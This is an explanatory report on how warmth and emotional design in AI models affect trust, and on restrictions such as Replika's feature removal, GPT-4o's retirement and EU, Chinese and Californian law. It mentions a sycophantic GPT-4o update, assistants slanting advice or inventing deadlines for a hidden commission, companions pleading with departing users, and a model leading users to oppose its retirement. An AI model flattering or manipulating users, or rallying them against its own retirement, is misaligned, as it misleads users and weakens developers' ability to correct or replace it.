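Differences between individuals also suggest that trust and reliance can diverge. In the flood trial, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly considered the assistant less honest and unbiased than others did, yet were more likely to follow its suggestion to reject the experts' budget. Agreeable people trusted the assistant more but followed it less. In the investment trial, participants who initially disagreed most with the assistant moved furthest towards its ranking, but judged its advice less correct. Their larger shift is partly arithmetic, because someone who already agrees can't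 move any closer. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much.

Trust and reliance are still related. People who rated the flood assistant as more honest and unbiased were more likely to follow it, whatever its style. But they gave these ratings after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant highly to justify having agreed with it.

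### When lower trust is an improvement

If a restriction did reduce trust, whether users gained would depend on when they stopped trusting the assistant. Suppose the firm's assistant is right about fees 90% of the time but right about which fund suits a customer only 40% of the time, and that a customer deciding alone is right 60% of the time about both. Over 100 decisions, half of each kind, she gets these results:

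| How she uses the assistant | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows all its advice | 65 |
| Follows half its advice, whatever the subject | 62.5 |
| Ignores it | 60 |
| Follows it on fees and decides about funds herself | 75 |

If a colder tone made her doubt everything equally, she would move from the first row towards the third and make more mistakes. She gains only if she doubts the assistant mainly where it is unreliable. Doubting it everywhere would help if it were usually worse than she is, but then the firm should fix or withdraw it.

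Most of the trials can't show which of these things happens. Yazan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose questions with no correct answer, so they measured how often people followed the assistant but not whether they were right to. The closest evidence comes from a task that Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues gave participants on the last day. A chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some plausible and some impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones.

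People whose chatbot had a memory accepted, on average, 0.12 more impossible suggestions each than people whose chatbot had none, a difference well within chance. They also accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions each (p = 0.027), but this result was exploratory and the researchers didn't correct it for multiple tests. If the second difference is real, removing memory would mostly make people turn down good suggestions and do little to protect them from bad ones. The task was to invent uses for a household object, which is very different from deciding where to put one's savings, so the comparison needs repeating with financial or medical advice.

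### Does a plain manner seem objective?

Removing warmth could make a slanted recommendation more credible if people take an unemotional reply as a sign that the assistant has no agenda. The flood trial gives this worry some support, since the plainest assistant changed people's confidence most. Yazan and colleagues suggest that it may have seemed cold but competent, whereas praise and tailoring may have made people suspect that an assistant was trying to persuade them.

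Their measurements don't confirm this. On one of their trust scales, participants rated whether the assistant was honest, had integrity and provided unbiased information. The plain assistant scored 5.09 out of 7 and the others between 4.79 and 4.87, a difference that chance could easily produce. The estimated effect of warmth on the score was −0.07 points, with a standard error of 0.13, so any gain in trust from a neutral tone was probably no more than about a third of a point. There was also no sign that this kind of trust explained why the plain assistant was more persuasive. The researchers call the scale "competent trust", but none of its three items covers competence, so it can't test the "competent" half of their explanation.

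The other trials provide little evidence that a plainer or colder style increases trust. In the investment trial, the flat, plain style didn't make people trust the assistant more, and they changed their rankings somewhat less often with it than with a style matched to their personality. In the four-week trial, people rated the colder chatbots as no more helpful than the friendlier ones. They found the colder versions more engaging as the month went on, but this doesn't show that they believed them more.

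None of the four trials directly measures whether neutrality itself adds credibility. The flood trial comes closest because one of its questions was about bias, but Yazan and colleagues report only the combined score. They also didn't ask participants whether they thought the assistant was trying to persuade them. A little extra credibility would be justified if a plainer model is also more accurate, as some experiments on warmth training suggest.

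Researchers could adapt the test that compares responses to good and bad advice. They would give the assistant a hidden commission, have it write in either a plain or a warm style, and then ask participants whether they thought it stood to gain from their choice. If a plain style makes the assistant seem more credible than it should, participants should accept more of the bad advice from the plain version and be less likely to suspect the commission.

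The flood trial suggests that people don't easily notice a slant in either style. All four assistants had instructions to present only one side of the argument, yet participants scored each one above the midpoint for being honest and unbiased.

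## What happened when companies and governments restricted emotional features

Companies and governments have also restricted products that people were already using. Companies usually change several other things at the same time, so these cases rarely isolate the effect of one restriction. But they show how users react when they are already attached to a product, which those trials couldn't.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

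Replika, a companion app from the American company Luka, let paying subscribers have sexual conversations with their companions, a feature called erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning its users. When users flirted with their companions, which used to flirt back, they now got replies such as "let's change the subject".

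*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| | Before the removal | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts with terms for mental-health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

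Negative posts rose from about 25% of the total to 38%. Their share hardly changed over the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year doesn't explain the rise. But people with a grievance are more likely to post, and the number of posts quadrupled, so the table reflects the mood of the forums more than that of the average user. The count of mental-health terms is also crude. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly described a struggle with mental health, and 32 blamed it on the changes to Replika.

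De Freitas and colleagues attribute the distress to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the companion a user knew is gone, even though the app still works. To test this, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn. The average was 51 if the companion became cold and rejected them, and 8 if nothing changed. The option to go back to the old version lowered the average to 39 for the cold companion but raised it to 16 for the unchanged one, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

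In another experiment, with 302 users, an update that improved the companion's language skills produced an average of 21, compared with 14 for no change. An update that let the companion fall in love with hundreds of other users at once produced an average of 40, although people agreed that it made the app more capable. People seem to mourn a change in the relationship more than a loss of quality. The updates were imagined, though, and a companion rejecting its user is a much harsher change than an assistant dropping its emojis.

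Replika changed in other ways besides losing erotic role-play. Users who had never paid for the feature also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. Luka may have adjusted its filters several times, and some users looked for ways around them. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to their old companions, with erotic role-play restored.

The study measured users' reactions but not whether fewer minors saw sexual content, the harm that prompted the Italian order. Removing the feature for adults did not settle the complaint about children. In 2025, the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million, partly because it still considered the age checks inadequate.

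### GPT-4o's replacement, return and retirement

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days because it made the model excessively flattering. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default that August. OpenAI claimed in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but many users found it cold.

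OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Within days, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users could keep the old model (Fortune, 2026). The company also promised a warmer GPT-5, according to IOL's *Users say ChatGPT update ruined their AI boyfriends* (2025). It announced a friendlier version on 15 August and described GPT-5.1, released in November, as warmer by default. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

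Attachment explains only part of the opposition. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users had built their work around the model's behavior and lost access to it without notice. Many objected to having no choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

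*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 of the movement's posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. The posts show that removing a model can damage trust in its developer as well as break users' attachment to it. Because they come from a campaign, they can't show how many of ChatGPT's users minded the change.

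It is also uncertain whether GPT-5 was less empathetic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, disputes that it was. Users may have been reacting to unfamiliar phrasing or new safety behaviour. OpenAI had replaced the whole model, including its abilities, style and safety training, so the protests can't be attributed to reduced warmth alone.

### How OpenAI measured emotional reliance

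In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is 1,500 people in every million. The company also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired replies in such conversations, using three measures:

| Who judged the replies | What they judged | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
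|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by its own estimate | Recent conversations with real users | GPT-5 as of 15 August | About 80% |
| Automated graders | More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | An earlier GPT-5 | 94% (from 50% of replies to 3%) |
| Mental-health clinicians | 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% |

OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies, and outside experts reviewed the guides. OpenAI used them both to train the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly reflects how well the model learned the company's own standard. The clinicians judged more independently and found the smallest improvement, though they also used a different model as the baseline. Across all the sensitive topics, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

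The 80% fall was measured against the version that OpenAI had just made friendlier. If the friendlier tone had increased replies that encouraged attachment, part of the fall only reversed that increase. All three figures measure what the model wrote, not whether attached users relied less on ChatGPT, saw more of their friends or moved to another app.

The update restricted one use of warmth but still let the model be warm. In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them, then explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it. The model has to recognise attachment to reply this way, so the restriction on its replies depends on more affective modelling.

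OpenAI announced another measure in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. When the system detects acute distress, it passes the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user chose. This may make the reply safer, but it deliberately makes the system less predictable, because the same question asked in a more distressed tone can go to a different model.

### Thirty disruptions compared

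*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares thirty changes to 19 platforms, including Replika and GPT-4o, that ended or altered people's relationships with an AI between February 2023 and May 2026. Half of the changes were made for safety or regulatory reasons. In late 2025, for example, Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and then barred them from open-ended chat.

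For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments. They estimated each forum's trend over the 90 days before the event, then looked for a jump during the next 14 days. They used three unrelated forums to account for wider changes in mood. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately. Suicidal expression, loneliness and depression rose more when a change removed something that supported the relationship, such as romantic conversation or the companion itself.

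These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical restriction. Except when users lost the companion completely, Do and colleagues included an event only if there was a documented negative reaction, so they left out changes that nobody minded. The classifiers were also trained on forums such as r/SuicideWatch, so they may sometimes have mistaken grief over a chatbot for suicidal thinking. And two weeks is too short to tell whether people recovered or were eventually better off.

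The way companies made these changes may have caused some of the harm. In 20 of the 30 cases, users received no adequate warning, and in 22 they received no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. All five restrictions on what users and companions could talk about came without adequate warning. Distress was greater on several measures when users received no practical help. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which advance warning reduced feelings of loss.

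Some users take the relationship elsewhere. When the companion app Soulmate closed, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users and found that many had tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Soulmate shut down completely, so its users had more reason to leave than users of a restricted app would. But if a restriction drives people to a service with fewer safeguards, it moves the risk to that service. The original company's figures will still improve.

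### What the laws restrict

The EU's AI Act contains two relevant bans, both in force since February 2025. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies even if the company does nothing harmful with the result. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques, whether or not the system infers emotions, if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

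The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban on inferring emotions to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm, so the ban doesn't cover inferences from the words someone writes. A call centre can't use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The investment firm's assistant falls outside the ban both because it reads text and because it talks to customers.

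The ban on manipulation could apply to the firm if its assistant invented a deadline and the woman lost her savings as a result. Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Losing a job might count as such a situation, but fear isn't one of the listed sources of vulnerability.

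China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies issued them (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rules cover services that imitate human personality and communication in continuous emotional interaction (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). Providers may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits.

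Article 13 of the final rules requires providers to identify security risks to users promptly and respond to them, according to the regulation database Digital Policy Alert's entry *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", so the duty may cover a user's risk of suicide. If it does, providers need some way to recognise distress. The December 2025 draft explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. Article 19 of the final rules, as Digital Policy Alert summarises it, requires a convenient way to leave. This is directly relevant to companion apps that send pleading messages when users say goodbye.

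California's law, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It neither defines nor bans manipulation, although the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 243* (2025) gives the law's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". Operators must maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default suggest a break at least every three hours and repeat that it isn't human. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, which would probably exempt the investment firm's assistant.

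| Rule | What it restricts or requires | Must providers detect distress? | Must they detect dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(f) | Bans inferring emotions at work and in education | No | No |
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | Bans harmful manipulative techniques | No | No |
| China | Requires protective measures in human-like services and limits content for minors | Yes, where it puts users at risk | Explicitly in the 2025 draft |
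| California | Requires disclosure and a suicide protocol | Only expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No |

It is too early to judge the newer laws by their results. By early October 2026, China's rules had been in force for less than three months. California's law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and operators must start reporting how many crisis referrals they make in July 2027. Those figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that operators' detection of distress had become more sensitive.

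### Banning an inference and requiring it

The EU's ban treats an inference about someone's emotions as a danger, while the Chinese and Californian rules rely on similar inferences to protect people. A company that sells schools an AI tutor that pupils talk to aloud could face both demands. In China, it may have to notice that a pupil is at risk. In the EU, it can't analyse the pupil's voice for signs of emotion unless an exception applies, and the Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Under its guidelines, a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education remains prohibited.

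The company could comply with both by analysing what the pupil says and ignoring how the pupil sounds. This removes much of the legal conflict, but a company can still exploit someone using an inference meant to protect them.

One solution is to restrict who can use the inference. The investment firm could run a separate distress detector that delays the transfer for a day and alerts a human adviser, but never passes its result to the sales system or stores it in the customer's profile. This would prevent later targeting, but the assistant would still read the woman's message to write its reply. The firm would therefore also have to remove the sales target or test whether fear changes the recommendation.

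Dependence is harder to detect than a crisis because it seldom shows in a single message. A provider would need to know how often someone uses the service and whether they have stopped seeing friends, so it would have to keep the kind of record that a limit on personalisation would delete. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries", which carry information about risk from one part of a user's history to another. They cover self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies produced with and without the summaries.

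When a problem is rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages that show real attachment and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If attachment appears in 0.03% of messages, as OpenAI estimates, 10,000 messages contain three real cases. The detector catches 2.7 of them on average and wrongly flags about ten other messages, so nearly four in five alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only adds a helpline number to the reply, but it matters more if the system ends the conversation or contacts someone else. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes notifying parents or a person the user has chosen.

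### Should companies limit human-like design?

The reactions to Replika and GPT-4o support limits in one respect, because users can't lose an attachment they never formed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists two features that make such attachments risky: the relationship has no natural end, and it depends on a product that the company may discontinue. Attachment can also make a harmful system harder to correct. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A company that profits from attachment has little reason to reduce it voluntarily.

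The evidence that human-like design makes people worse off is less clear. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people. Talking to ChatGPT by voice made no difference to their outcomes. The heaviest users fared worst on average, but this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

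Critics of limits can also point to a study, cited by De Freitas and colleagues, that found companions reduce loneliness. In a survey of 101 Replika users by the same researchers, people felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not than to a close family member. The participants came from Replika forums, so they were probably more devoted than most users. For someone with few other people to talk to, a colder companion may mean less company and no added protection. Adults may also reasonably object when a company changes a relationship they chose and paid for.

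Both sides have better evidence about when to impose limits than about warmth itself. A limit that applies from a user's first conversation avoids the grief that followed sudden removals. For existing users, the company can give notice, let them export their data and keep the old version available for a time, unless that version is dangerous. Changing only the harmful behaviour may also help. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that people recognise a companion by its appearance or voice, its usual behaviour and their shared history. On this account, a company could stop a companion from pleading with users who want to leave but keep its memories and way of speaking. Ru's proposal concerns robots and hasn't been tested as a whole.

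Users' protests are weak evidence about whether they were right to trust the system, because people can be attached to a system that gives bad advice. Trust is warranted when the system is competent and honest and the user has good reason to think so. A writer who had learned over months which tasks GPT-4o did well had some warranted trust in it, and replacing the model without notice made that knowledge less useful. A user who believed its investment advice because its replies were kind had little reason to trust that advice.

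If the woman with the savings trusted her assistant only as far as was warranted, she would stop following its recommendations once she learned they were unreliable, although she might still want to talk to it. A company could measure attachment and warranted trust separately by asking users how much they would miss the assistant and testing whether they reject its bad advice. A restriction that lowers only attachment has not made people better at judging what the assistant tells them.
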